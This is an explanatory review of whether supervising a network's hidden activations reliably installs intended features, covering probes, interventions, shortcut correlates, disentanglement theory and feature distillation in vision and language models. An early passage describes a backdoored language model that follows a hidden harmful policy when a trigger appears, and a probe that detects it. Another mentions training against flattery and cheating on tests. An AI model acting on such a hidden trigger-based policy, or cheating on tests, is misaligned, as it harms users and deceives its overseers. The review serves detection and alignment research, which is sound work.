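# Can supervising internal activations reliably install desired representations in a model?

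## What does it mean to supervise a model's internal activations?

Activation supervision trains a neural network partly by scoring its hidden activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Ordinary training scores only the output. The target for the activations can be another network's activations, a brain recording, a label for a concept, or a rule that a certain concept should not influence the output. Researchers have used the method to compress large networks into small ones, train image generators and build models of the visual system. More recently, they have tried it on language models to discourage flattery, cheating on tests and harmful answers.

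A network whose activations score well may have learned the feature the engineers intended, or something else that scores just as well. Even if it has learned the intended feature, the network may never use it.

### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies and adds them using its weights (the numbers adjusted during training), applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation, or hidden state. A list of d numbers is also a point in d-dimensional space, so activations can be close together, far apart, or shifted in some direction.

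In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer produces one such list for each token (a word or a piece of one). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes the activation at a given layer as the initial encoding of the input plus everything the modules up to that layer have added. Information from an early layer can therefore stay available to later layers, even if they don't use it.

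A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes in its activations, such as the presence of a dog. Single units, or neurons, often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers usually look for a direction instead. A direction is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the activation that is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. The simplest way to find one is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation over inputs without the concept from the average over inputs with it.

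An experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), described by Barez and colleagues, shows how little this can require. The language model behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then followed a hidden harmful policy. The researchers took short exchanges in which an assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous, and computed the difference between the mean activations for "yes" and "no" answers. Although none of these exchanges contained the trigger, the resulting direction picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. (AUROC measures how well a detector ranks positive cases above negative ones; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.) The researchers' explanation was that triggered and untriggered activations lay so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them.

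A linear probe finds a direction by fitting a classifier, ŷ = g(Wh + b), to labelled examples. Here h is the activation, W and b are the fitted parameters, and g turns the result into a prediction ŷ. The network's own weights are unchanged. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the name to Alain and Bengio, who used such classifiers to follow how representations change from layer to layer. A probe and a difference of means can give different directions for the same concept, because the probe is fitted to separate the examples as well as possible, while the difference of means measures how the activation shifts when the concept appears.

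Probe scores can mislead in both directions. A low score does not prove that the feature is missing, since the network may encode it in a form that no linear probe can recover. The same survey cites a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages. A high score can occur because the probe has learned the task itself. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) probed BERT, an early language model, for the logical relation between paired words in two sentences, and got close to 100% accuracy at almost every location. In the lower layers, the probes also did well on a control task with random labels, probably because those layers hold the identity of each word and a probe can memorise the pairs.

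### What output training leaves open

Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The slope of the loss for each weight is how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope (new weight = old weight − step size × slope) and repeats this many times. Backpropagation computes the slopes, starting at the output and working backwards through the layers. The hidden activations also change, but only because changing them lowers the loss. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out that if two features lower the loss equally well, training doesn't favor either.

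Geiger and colleagues built a network small enough to check this by hand. It takes three whole numbers, i, j and k, and outputs their sum. Its hidden layer has three units, which compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. With output weights of 0, 1 and 0, the network copies the total from the middle unit. With weights of 1, 0 and 1, it adds the first and third units to get (i + j) + k, which is the same sum. The two networks agree on every possible input, so no loss on their outputs can distinguish them, even though they use different hidden units to produce the sum.

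The difference matters more in realistic tasks. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés. The model may well encode each applicant's gender, which is easy to infer from a résumé, but it should not use gender to score applicants. If gender correlated with past hiring decisions in the training data, a model that relies on gender could fit the data about as well as one that relies on experience. An engineer cannot tell from the training loss alone which of the two models training produced.

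Training text teaches a language model many things at once. *Intentionally designing the future of AI* is an essay by Goodfire, a company that develops training methods of this kind and to which Fel and colleagues also belong. It examines the effect of one training text, in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. The text strengthened features for maths and pirate speech, but also features for encouraging language and for transitional phrases that begin with "So", neither of which anyone had wanted to teach.

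Alignment training, which is meant to make models behave well, has a related problem. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that it "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This may be because a broad disposition and a narrow habit produce the same answers on the training prompts, so the loss cannot favour the disposition, though other causes could produce the same pattern. This possible explanation shows why supervising activations directly is appealing. *What do your logits know?* (2026) summarises earlier probing work as showing that a language model's hidden states hold information well beyond what appears in its next-token predictions. Training on outputs affects much of that information only indirectly.

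### The loss and its targets

Nearly all the methods share one template:

total loss = task loss + λ × activation loss

The task loss is the loss the network would ordinarily train on. The activation loss measures how far the activations at a chosen layer are from where the engineers want them, and the number λ (lambda) sets its weight. When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. Fel and colleagues derive the template from a stricter problem: finding the lowest task loss among networks whose violation of the rule stays below some tolerance. They add that a finite λ need not enforce the rule exactly. Gradient descent will leave some violation in place if that lowers the task loss enough. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the activation term is subtracted from the reward.

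What varies is the activation target, the value or pattern that the activations should match. The main kinds are these:

- A teacher's features: for each input, the activation should match that of another, already trained network.
- A similarity pattern: inputs that a brain or another model represents as alike should get similar activations, whatever the individual numbers are.
- A concept label: a chosen place in the network should hold the value of a named concept, such as the colour of a bird's wing.
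- A causal role: swapping the activation at a chosen place should change the output in the way that a given algorithm prescribes.
- A penalty on an unwanted concept: the activations should not contain it, or the output should not depend on it.

In the simplest case, the activation loss is the squared distance between a target vector and the activation at layer 6 of a twelve-layer network. Layers 7 to 12 don't affect that distance, so the loss has zero gradient with respect to their weights and updates only layers 1 to 6. Whether the later layers come to use the new feature depends on the task loss, which may not train them to. The same holds when the target is a similarity pattern or a concept label, as long as the loss is computed from a single layer. Losses that supervise a feature's causal role or penalize the output's dependence on a feature are different, because computing them requires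 running the later layers to measure the effect on the output.

### Encoding and reliance

The résumé screener shows how the two versions of the penalty in that list differ. Suppose an applicant's last hidden activation z has just two numbers, 5 for experience and +1 or −1 for gender, and the score is a weighted sum of them. With weights 2 and 0, the applicant scores 10 regardless of gender. With weights 2 and 0.5, the score is 10.5 or 9.5, depending on gender. A probe can predict gender perfectly from the activation in both screeners, but only the second screener discriminates by gender.

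In general, let v be the gender direction and w the weights of the score. Changing the gender on an otherwise identical résumé shifts the activation z by some amount δ along v, and the score by δ × (w·v), where w·v is the dot product of the two vectors. The activation encodes gender if δ is not zero. Reliance is how much the output depends on the concept, and it requires both δ and w·v to be nonzero. Fel and colleagues show that for a linear score like this one, a family of reliance measures, some based on slopes and others on deleting or swapping the concept's coordinate, are all zero exactly when w·v = 0. With nonlinear readouts the measures can disagree, and all of them depend on how accurately v represents gender. If v also carries years of experience, a penalty on it will also discourage the screener from using experience, which is a legitimate qualification.

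Erasing a concept is often the wrong aim. To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise that the request is harmful, so it must encode harmfulness and rely on that encoding while keeping harmful content out of its answer. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant to a concept's expression as well as predictive of it. The looser definition of a feature, as any property the network encodes, is more useful for judging activation supervision, because a network might encode a property without using it.

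### Four tests

Training has installed a feature if the feature can be read from the activations, later layers use it, it is correct on new kinds of input, and it survives further training.

Researchers use a probe to test whether information can be read from a model's activations. They score the probe on held-out examples and compare the result with performance on a control task. A good result supports the claim that the activations contain the information. Barez and colleagues list the stronger claim, that the model uses the information, among the inappropriate conclusions to draw from probing.

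Testing whether a model uses a representation requires an intervention, which means overwriting the activation and observing the output. When the adding network receives 1, 2 and 3, its first unit holds 3, its second 6 and its third 3. For the inputs 4, 5 and 6, the first unit holds 9. If that 9 replaces the 3 in the original run, the effect depends on the output weights. With weights of 1, 0 and 1, the output changes from 6 to 12, which equals 4 + 5 + 3. With the weights that Geiger and colleagues chose, 0, 1 and 0, the output stays at 6. The first unit has no effect on the output in that case, even though it encodes the sum of the first two inputs without error and a probe can read it perfectly.

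Suppose further that someone had trained this network with an activation loss that penalizes any difference between the first unit and i + j. The task loss, the activation loss and all the gradients are zero, so gradient descent makes no further changes. The feature still passes the first test but fails the second, and this is only the simplest way a network can satisfy such a loss without the intended result.

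One can also delete a value instead of swapping it. In amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues (2021) remove the direction w that a probe has found from the activation h, leaving h − (h·w / w·w) w, and then measure how much worse the model does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) recounts their finding that how well a probe reads a property need not correlate with how much the task depends on it. Deletion can make a feature that matters look unused, because the model's performance will not drop if it holds a second copy of the information somewhere else.

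The third test uses data in which the intended feature and its most likely substitute disagree. Waterbirds, a standard example, is a set of composite photographs of land birds and waterbirds against land or water. Fel and colleagues built a version with 2,066 training birds, all on the background that matches their kind. A network could therefore classify every training bird correctly from the background alone, and the training data could not reveal that it was doing so. Their test set showed each of 256 other birds on both backgrounds. After ordinary training, a large vision model got only 51.6% right in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, which is about chance.

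To test whether a feature lasts, researchers can remove the activation loss, continue training on the task or on new data, and repeat the other measurements. Reusing the original probe tests whether the concept is still represented along the same direction. Training a new probe on the new activations tests whether any linear classifier can still detect the concept at that layer. If only the new probe succeeds, the concept has survived but moved, and a monitor that still uses the old direction will miss it.

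## Why can an activation loss be satisfied without the intended feature?

An activation loss compares part of a network's activations with a target on a finite set of inputs. Something other than the intended concept may match the target on those inputs, and later layers may never use the part that matches. The loss also does not constrain the rest of the activations, and further training without it can undo its effect.

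### A correlate can match the target

Suppose a unit should hold 1 when a photograph shows a dog and 0 when it doesn't, and that in 98 of 100 training photographs a dog and a collar are either both present or both absent. A unit that detects collars is off by 1 on the other two photographs, so its mean squared error is 2/100 = 0.02. On photographs where dogs and collars match only half the time, the same unit has an error of 0.5, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always holding 0.5. An engineer who sees only the training error can't tell the collar detector from a dog detector that gets two photographs wrong.

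A perfect dog detector would have zero loss, so gradient descent is under some pressure to find it, but the collar may be much easier to detect. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separately varied how well a feature predicts the label and how easily a network can extract it. Ease of extraction could outweigh predictive value, so networks relied on the easier feature more than its predictive value justified.

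Sometimes a substitute for the intended feature minimises the loss. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (Funke, Vicol et al., 2021) analyses a linear problem with two quantities whose correlation is 0.8. The model receives a noisy reading of each and is trained to estimate both true values. Because each reading also carries information about the other quantity, the estimate with the smallest squared error is 0.81 times a quantity's own reading plus 0.14 times the other's. More data would not remove the 0.14 term. These estimates explain 91.9% of the variance in training and 87.6% once the correlation disappears. Forcing the two estimates to be statistically independent lowered these figures to 69.8% and 65.0%, because the true quantities are not independent. Requiring independence only among cases that share the same true value gave 90.9% in both settings.

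When a concept is rare, a classifier can achieve a low loss by always predicting "absent", because that is usually correct. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained small linear classifiers together with a small language model to keep chosen words detectable in its hidden states. With 8 or 64 words, newly fitted probes reached an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 when the model was trained without the classifiers. With 512 words, many of them rare, the classifiers minimised their loss by always predicting "absent", and a new probe could not detect the words. Reweighting the loss so that presence and absence counted equally raised the AUROC to between 0.97 and 0.99, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

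An activation loss can also fall because the head learns the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this in probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. A probe might identify each word from its activations and memorise the word's usual part of speech. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same wherever the word appears, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They called the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. If an activation loss uses a head that flexible, the head can lower the loss using word identity, which the activations already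 contain, leaving little pressure on the network to change.

The control measures only memorisation of word identity, and only for words that appear in the training data. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same label, so memorisation is the best strategy. Researchers now design the control around the correlate they suspect the probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. In the two language models tested, the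 real probes beat this control by 0.284 and 0.263 in AUROC on average, so they detect more than position.

### Later layers may ignore the supervised value

As in the adding network, a unit can match its target exactly even if the output does not depend on that unit. For example, suppose the activation is h = (c, a, b), where c is the concept, and the output is a + b. The activation loss, (h₁ − c)², is zero, but overwriting h₁ does not change the output.

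Ordinary training will begin to connect that coordinate to the output if the output errors correlate with c. The coordinate's output weight starts at zero, and the loss gradient for that weight is proportional to the average of (output − correct answer) × c. If a + b is already correct, every term in that average is zero, so the weight stays at zero.

Networks carry a lot of unused information even without an activation loss. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the image patches containing objects, yet overwriting those patches had little effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the same patches influenced the answer, although the probe could barely read the count from them. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compared sentence models trained on tasks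 that required a property, such as tense, with models trained on tasks that didn't. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both.

A probe can even point the loss at a direction that the network doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, split activations into uncorrelated directions and derived the weight that a least-squares probe puts on each:

weight = covariance with the concept / (variance along the direction + r)

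Here r grows with the penalty on large weights and is zero without one. When r is zero, a direction with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001 gets a weight of 10, while a direction with covariance 0.5 and variance 1 gets a weight of 0.5. The probe may therefore point mostly along directions in which the activations hardly vary.

Emneby and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7B with probes for a person's year of birth. Replacing one person's value with another's along the unpenalised probe's direction left the error at 13.7, the same as doing nothing. A penalised probe reduced it to 7.1, and a direction trained on the results of such swaps reduced it to 6.4. The unpenalised probe predicted birth years most accurately of the three, though they measured this on the prompts they had used to fit it. *Decodability is Not Causality* reports a similar problem with a probe for truthfulness. Selecting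 features by both their activity and their alignment with the probe flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as selecting by alignment alone.

### The rest of the activation stays free

Suppose instead that h = (c, c, b) and the output is the sum of the last two coordinates. The output now depends on the concept, but only through the second coordinate, which the activation loss does not constrain. Editing the first coordinate still does not change the output. Penalizing an unwanted concept has the same weakness, since the network can carry the information along another direction, as Fel and colleagues note.

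Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, proved a version of this for models that generate images from a list of coordinates. Suppose the training images are labelled with an object's size. The size coordinate is consistent if changing the other coordinates never alters the size, and restricted if changing it alters only the size. For a network that encodes images, restriction means that changing an object's size moves only the size coordinate. Size labels guarantee consistency but not restriction, so the unlabelled coordinates can still vary with size. Labelling the other factors too would guarantee both. The theorem assumes that the model matches the joint distribution of images and labels exactly and that every factor can be recovered from the image.

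*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) examines how much hidden activations can vary without changing the output of a network with two linear layers, where the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but not the output. The paper's results apply to networks that have reached the lowest possible squared error and whose hidden layer is at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output. They need no assumptions about the structure of the data or the training algorithm. Within this set of solutions, the hidden activations can be almost anything. For example, the researchers chose weights for one task that arranged the activations in the shape of an elephant. Networks with identical hidden activations can also compute different functions, because W₂ can differ.

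Nonlinear networks have similar freedom. Braun and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits, then optimised its hidden activations for 1,024 training images until together they resembled a picture of two elephants. They required the predicted class of every training image to stay the same throughout. The activation supervision succeeded even though its target was meaningless. A network that meets its activation loss and keeps its accuracy on the training data may therefore make no use of the target.

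### Later training can move or drop the feature

Once engineers remove the activation loss, its gradient no longer holds the feature in place. If the task doesn't use the feature, weight decay alone, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, will tend to erase it. Training can also move a feature that the task does use, as long as later weights change to match. In the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, a decoder fitted at the start quickly failed during a random walk through solutions with identical outputs.

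Dingeto found much the same during ordinary continued training, which uses gradient descent rather than a random walk. Probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. A linear map with an offset, fitted between the old and new activations without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases tested, so the information had survived. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) showed that fine-tuning changes the features of its training inputs more than those of other inputs. A feature could therefore keep working on the new task and fail elsewhere.

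The method of further training also matters. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four language models on mathematics or programming, either by imitating example answers or by reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. Imitation shifted measures of alignment, such as refusal and truthfulness, by an average of 4.96 percentage points, compared with 1.53 for reinforcement learning. Imitation also weakened the internal separation between aligned and misaligned behaviour, which reinforcement learning largely preserved. Under imitation, the activations kept moving away from their starting point even when behaviour partly recovered, so a behavioural test can miss the change. Penalising departures from the original model's outputs reduced the drift in two of the models from 4.68 to 2.29 points, but it also suppressed some beneficial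 changes. Activation supervision had not installed any of these features, and features it does install may be more or less durable than these.

### What a few labels add

The problem is even harder when the activations have no target. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can guarantee finding, from the data alone, a representation in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor, such as shape or size. For example, suppose two factors, z₁ and z₂, are independent and have the same bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and have that same distribution. A model built on the mixtures can produce the same images, equally often, as a model built on the original factors, so no number of images is enough to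 tell which model is right.

The theorem assumes at least two independent factors, a learner that sees only the images, and no built-in preference among models. Real data and networks may have structure that helps, so the theorem does not rule out success in practice. But in a study of more than 12,000 models, the random seed and training settings mattered more than the method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without labels. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) proved that if a model assumes independent factors but the real ones are correlated, a representation that separates them cannot achieve the best fit to the data.

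The impossibility theorem no longer applies when the learner sees some true values of the factors. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on four image datasets with known factors. Labels for 100 or 1,000 images were enough to pick out good models, and 100 images made up only 0.01% to 0.5% of the data. Adding the labels to the training loss worked better than using them only for selection, with better results in 70.5% of trials with 100 labels. Making the labels coarse, or 10% of them random, did little harm. But the standard setup labels every factor for the chosen images, which is far more than an engineer supplies by labelling one concept in a language model. When only two factors were labelled, on only 100 images, adding the labels to the loss gave no advantage over selection.

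Adding labels after training can't always repair the representation. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) considers a network that sees two handwritten digits and learns only from their sum. A few labels can correct the network if it consistently swaps the names of two digits, but renaming can't separate two different digits that it treats as the same one.

### Why training may find the intended feature anyway

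The theorems show which bad solutions exist, but not how often training reaches them. Shu and colleagues found that consistency and restriction were strongly correlated across 864 models, even though they had trained each model for only one of the two. They attributed the correlation to the models' inductive biases but did not explain what causes those biases.

Noise in the weights can favour a network that reads the supervised unit over one that ignores it. For the linear networks above, Braun and colleagues proved that the expected loss under suitably scaled weight noise rises with the sum of the squared hidden activations and squared output weights. Suppose a concept takes the values +1 and −1 over 100 examples, the output should equal it, and an activation loss already makes one unit hold it. Reading that unit with a weight of 1 gives a sum of 100 + 1 = 101. Building a second copy and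 reading that instead gives 200 + 1 = 201. Weight decay has a similar effect. In nonlinear digit classifiers, extra neurons whose outputs were unused made accuracy fall faster as weight noise increased.

Requiring robustness to noisy inputs or low error on new data is less helpful. In the same linear analysis, neither requirement forced the hidden layer to reflect the structure of the task. In the example from Funke and colleagues, noisy inputs were the reason to use information from a correlate.

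A narrow layer also leaves less room for copies. If it has a single hidden unit, the supervised value is the only one that later layers can use. Using a concept to distinguish many classes can also help, because the concept is then harder to replace with one shortcut. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proved that hidden concepts can be identified without assuming a particular form, provided the classes are diverse enough.

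### When activation supervision should work

Taken together, the gaps and the pressures against them suggest four conditions that experiments can test:

- **The training data separate the concept from its likely correlates.** With an activation loss weighted at 0.1, the collar detector costs 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 on the original photographs and 0.05 when collars and dogs agree half the time. If using collars lowers the task loss by 0.01, training has a reason to keep the collar detector in the first case but not in the second.
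- **The task needs the feature, and the supervised location is the easiest place to get it.** Otherwise the loss has to cover the feature's use. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) does this by swapping activations between inputs and training the network to respond as a chosen causal model would.
- **Copies elsewhere are costly.** Narrow layers, weight penalties and labels for the other factors should all make an intervention on the supervised location more effective. A wide layer with one labelled coordinate should be the hardest case.
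- **Something maintains the feature during later training.** This could be the activation loss itself, a penalty on departing from the earlier model, or a new task that still needs the feature. If only the new task maintains it, the feature may move, so a refitted probe should find it more reliably than the original one.

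## Does copying a teacher's hidden features give a student the same features?

Feature distillation trains a student network, usually smaller than its teacher, to match the teacher's activations. Because every input comes with a complete target vector, this constrains the student much more than a label for one concept, which leaves most of an activation unconstrained. Distillation often makes students more accurate, but that doesn't show that they have acquired the teacher's features, because matching a teacher might help simply by making a network easier to train.

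### How feature distillation works

Ordinary distillation uses only the teacher's outputs. For one photograph, the teacher might answer 70% cat, 25% lynx and 5% dog, and the student learns to reproduce those probabilities, which carry more information than the label "cat". Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, extended the idea to hidden layers:

1. Choose a layer in the teacher and a layer in the student, both somewhere in the middle.
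2. Attach a projector to the student's layer. This is a small trainable map P whose output has as many numbers as the teacher's layer.
3. Run each image through both networks and minimise ½‖t − P(h)‖², where t is the teacher's activation and h the student's. This trains the projector and the student's layers up to the chosen one, while the teacher stays fixed.
4. Drop the projector and train the whole student on the labels and the teacher's outputs.

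Many later methods combine the last two steps by adding the matching term, weighted by λ, to the task loss. Image generators now learn from vision encoders in much the same way.

Romero and colleagues used a teacher with about 9 million parameters to train a student with about 2.5 million. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the teacher scored 90.18% and the student scored 91.61%, so the student can't be an exact copy of the teacher. The hidden targets seem to have helped mainly by making the student, a thin network with 17 convolutional layers, trainable at all. When the researchers trained the first half of the student on class labels instead, the second stage of training failed.

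### What a projector can absorb

The teacher and student have different widths and don't arrange their features in the same order, so a projector P has to translate between them. The loss compares P(h) with the teacher's activation, but the student's later layers receive h, the activation before projection. Suppose the teacher's unit holds 1 when there is a dog, the student's holds 0.01, and the projector multiplies by 100. The loss is zero, but the student's next layer receives only the faint 0.01. A linear projector can also undo mixing. If two student units hold a + b and a − b, the projector can recover the teacher's a and b exactly by taking half their sum and half their difference.

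A projector with its own hidden layers can compute more than one without them. Like Hewitt and Liang's flexible probes, it might itself compute "dog" from edges and textures that the student's layer already represented.

For a linear projector P, the gradient that reaches the student's activation h is Pᵀ(Ph − t), where t is the teacher's activation. This gradient shrinks as changes to the projector alone bring Ph closer to t, and it is zero along any direction of h that P maps to zero.

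Removing the projector would not necessarily help. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation*, found that adding one helped even when teacher and student had the same width. Miles and Mikolajczyk (2023), in *Understanding the Role of the Projector in Knowledge Distillation*, showed mathematically that the projector's weights encode information about past examples, so the student's gradient on one image also reflects how that image relates to others. Both papers measure success by task performance, which a projector could improve partly by letting the student copy the teacher less closely.

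### Why copying often fails in narrow vision transformers

Copying features works well between vision transformers of similar size, but often fails when the student is much smaller. These models cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In *Distillation Dynamics*, Tian, Xu and Li (2025) used a teacher, CaiT-S24, with 384 numbers (channels) per token, and a student, DeiT-Tiny, with 192. Trained on the teacher's outputs, the student classified 76.99% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When it was also trained to copy the teacher's last layer through a projector, accuracy fell to 76.72%. Matching the last layer's spatial frequencies instead gave 76.83%, and halving the weight of that loss lowered accuracy to 76.48%. The copying student was still behind after 500 passes through the data instead of 300, with 77.59% against 78.07% for training on outputs alone.

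The paper's explanation is that the teacher's activations change in two phases, becoming more concentrated up to about layer 9 of 24 and then spreading out again. The student is too narrow to imitate the second phase, so copying the last layer pulls it away from a solution that suits its size. Students trained only on outputs developed a similar two-phase pattern, and copying the last layer disturbed it. That fits the explanation, but the disturbance could also be a side effect of whatever lowered the accuracy.

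In a second paper, *From Per-Image Low-Rank to Encoding Mismatch*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) measured how many directions it takes to capture 95% of the energy (the sum of squares) in the teacher's last layer. For about 99% of images, 61 directions were enough if each image could have its own set. An image's features are low-rank in this sense, so 192 channels should be plenty for a single image. But a linear projector has to use the same directions for every image, and a shared set needed 302 directions to capture 95% of the energy for 99% of images. Capturing 90% took 247 shared directions, and 80% took 167. Even an ideal student with 192 channels and a linear projector would therefore lose more than a tenth of the energy on some images.

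Their second argument is that every token spreads its energy over nearly all the channels. They applied a Fourier transform across each token's channels and found that capturing 90% of the energy took about 90% of the frequencies in every model they tried. This is weak evidence, because a token with all its energy in one channel has a perfectly flat Fourier spectrum and would give the same result. The finding also held when the channels were randomly reordered, but shuffling tends to flatten the spectrum of almost any vector. So the case for an encoding mismatch depends on the gap between 61 and 302.

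Tian and colleagues tried two remedies. Lift adds a linear map from 192 to 384 channels after the student's last layer and keeps it after training, so the classifier takes the 384-channel activation as input. WideLast widens only the student's final block to 384 channels. The table gives the better result where they tried two feature losses. The plain student's figures in the last two rows come from *Distillation Dynamics*, which used the same teacher and student.

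| Training signal | Plain DeiT-Tiny | Lift | WideLast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 74.86% | 75.41% | 75.54% |
| Labels and teacher's features | 75.07% | 76.61% | 77.15% |
| Teacher's outputs | 76.99% | 77.23% | 77.88% |
| Teacher's outputs and last-layer features | 76.83% | 77.53% | 78.23% |

Feature copying accounts for little of the paper's headline gain, a rise from 74.86% to 77.53% and 78.23%. The modified students reach 77.23% and 77.88% with the teacher's outputs alone, so the features add 0.30 and 0.35 points. Without the outputs, the features add 1.20 and 1.61 points. The student could therefore have gained much of the features' benefit from the outputs.

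Both remedies also help without a teacher, which Tian and colleagues take as evidence that the narrow last layer is itself a bottleneck. A control supports this for WideLast, since widening every layer slightly used more parameters but reached only 75.15%. The evidence for Lift is weaker. A linear map can't create new directions, so the lifted activations still span at most 192 of the 384 dimensions. The gain also depends on the classifier's input. Averaging over the patches gave 75.41%, but the standard classification token gave 74.60%, below the plain network.

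Another possible reason Lift works is that the student's classifier computes its answer from the same activation that is matched to the teacher's, so the task loss trains the classifier to use it. In the version that failed, the projector was a side branch that the classifier never read. The experiments don't separate this explanation from the effect of extra width.

### Does the student resemble its teacher or only perform like it?

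In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a student to match the outputs of an image classifier with the same design, so the student could in principle have become an exact copy. Its fidelity, which is how often it gave the same answer as its teacher, right or wrong, was only 77.2% on test images.

Their hidden activations looked much more alike. The researchers measured this with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between pairs of inputs in one network with those in the other, with 1.0 as a perfect match. CKA was 0.94, 0.93 and 0.89 at three depths in the network. Starting the student from the teacher's initial weights raised CKA slightly at every depth, but agreement stayed at 77.1%. Two networks can therefore have very similar activations by this measure and still disagree on almost a quarter of inputs.

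Much of the disagreement came from optimisation. In a simplified version of the experiment, the student matched the teacher on only 79% of its training images, and on 83% after nearly 17 times as much training. The researchers then started students at points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started 25% of the way to the teacher still matched it poorly after training, but those that started 37.5% of the way reached nearly 100% agreement. So a perfect copy existed, but gradient descent didn't find it from random weights. Width can't explain the failure, because the student was as wide as the teacher.

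A student's features can also move towards the teacher's without any activation loss. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of students that differed only in whether they learned from labels or from a teacher's outputs. With a tenth of the CIFAR-100 photographs, students reached 35.4% accuracy when trained on labels and 60.8% when trained on the teacher's outputs. In image classification, the distilled students also had higher CKA with the teacher, especially when data were scarce. In language modelling, distillation also improved the students when data were scarce, but it often lowered their CKA with the teacher. To show what feature copying adds, an experiment therefore needs to include a student trained on the teacher's outputs alone.

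### Do language-model students keep the teacher's circuits?

A circuit is the set of components in a network that together carry out a task. In a language model, many of these components are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Two studies compared the circuits of GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with those of DistilGPT-2, a six-layer student trained to match GPT-2's outputs.

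Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, used a task in which the model continues a sequence of numbers scattered through a text. They identified the role of each important head and disabled the heads one at a time. The student appears to have kept the teacher's main steps but lost the backups. It had counterparts for three of the teacher's four kinds of head, but depended on them far more. Disabling the head that detects numbers removed 88% of the student's preference for the right answer, compared with 33% of the teacher's. For the head that finds the next number, the figures were 78% and 35%. The student also did the work of two of the teacher's layers in one.

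In *What Survives Distillation?*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) found that one circuit survived distillation and another did not. The surviving circuit handles sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should complete the second year so that it is later than the first. The student scored 87.3% on this task and the teacher 94.0%. The attention pattern of a head in the student's layer 4 closely matched that of the teacher's comparison head in layer 9, with a correlation of 0.945.

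The other task uses sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the park. Ben gave a ball to", which should continue with "Anna". The teacher chose the right name 94.8% of the time and the student 35.2%, which is worse than guessing. Some of the student's heads had attention patterns that correlated at up to 0.78 with those of the teacher's name-moving heads, but none of them favoured the correct name. Similar attention is therefore poor evidence of similar function. This also weakens the case that the other circuit survived, because the researchers did not intervene on the student's comparison head. Distillation may not have caused the loss of the name-moving circuit, because 19 of the 24 heads in the teacher's circuit are in layers that the student doesn't have.

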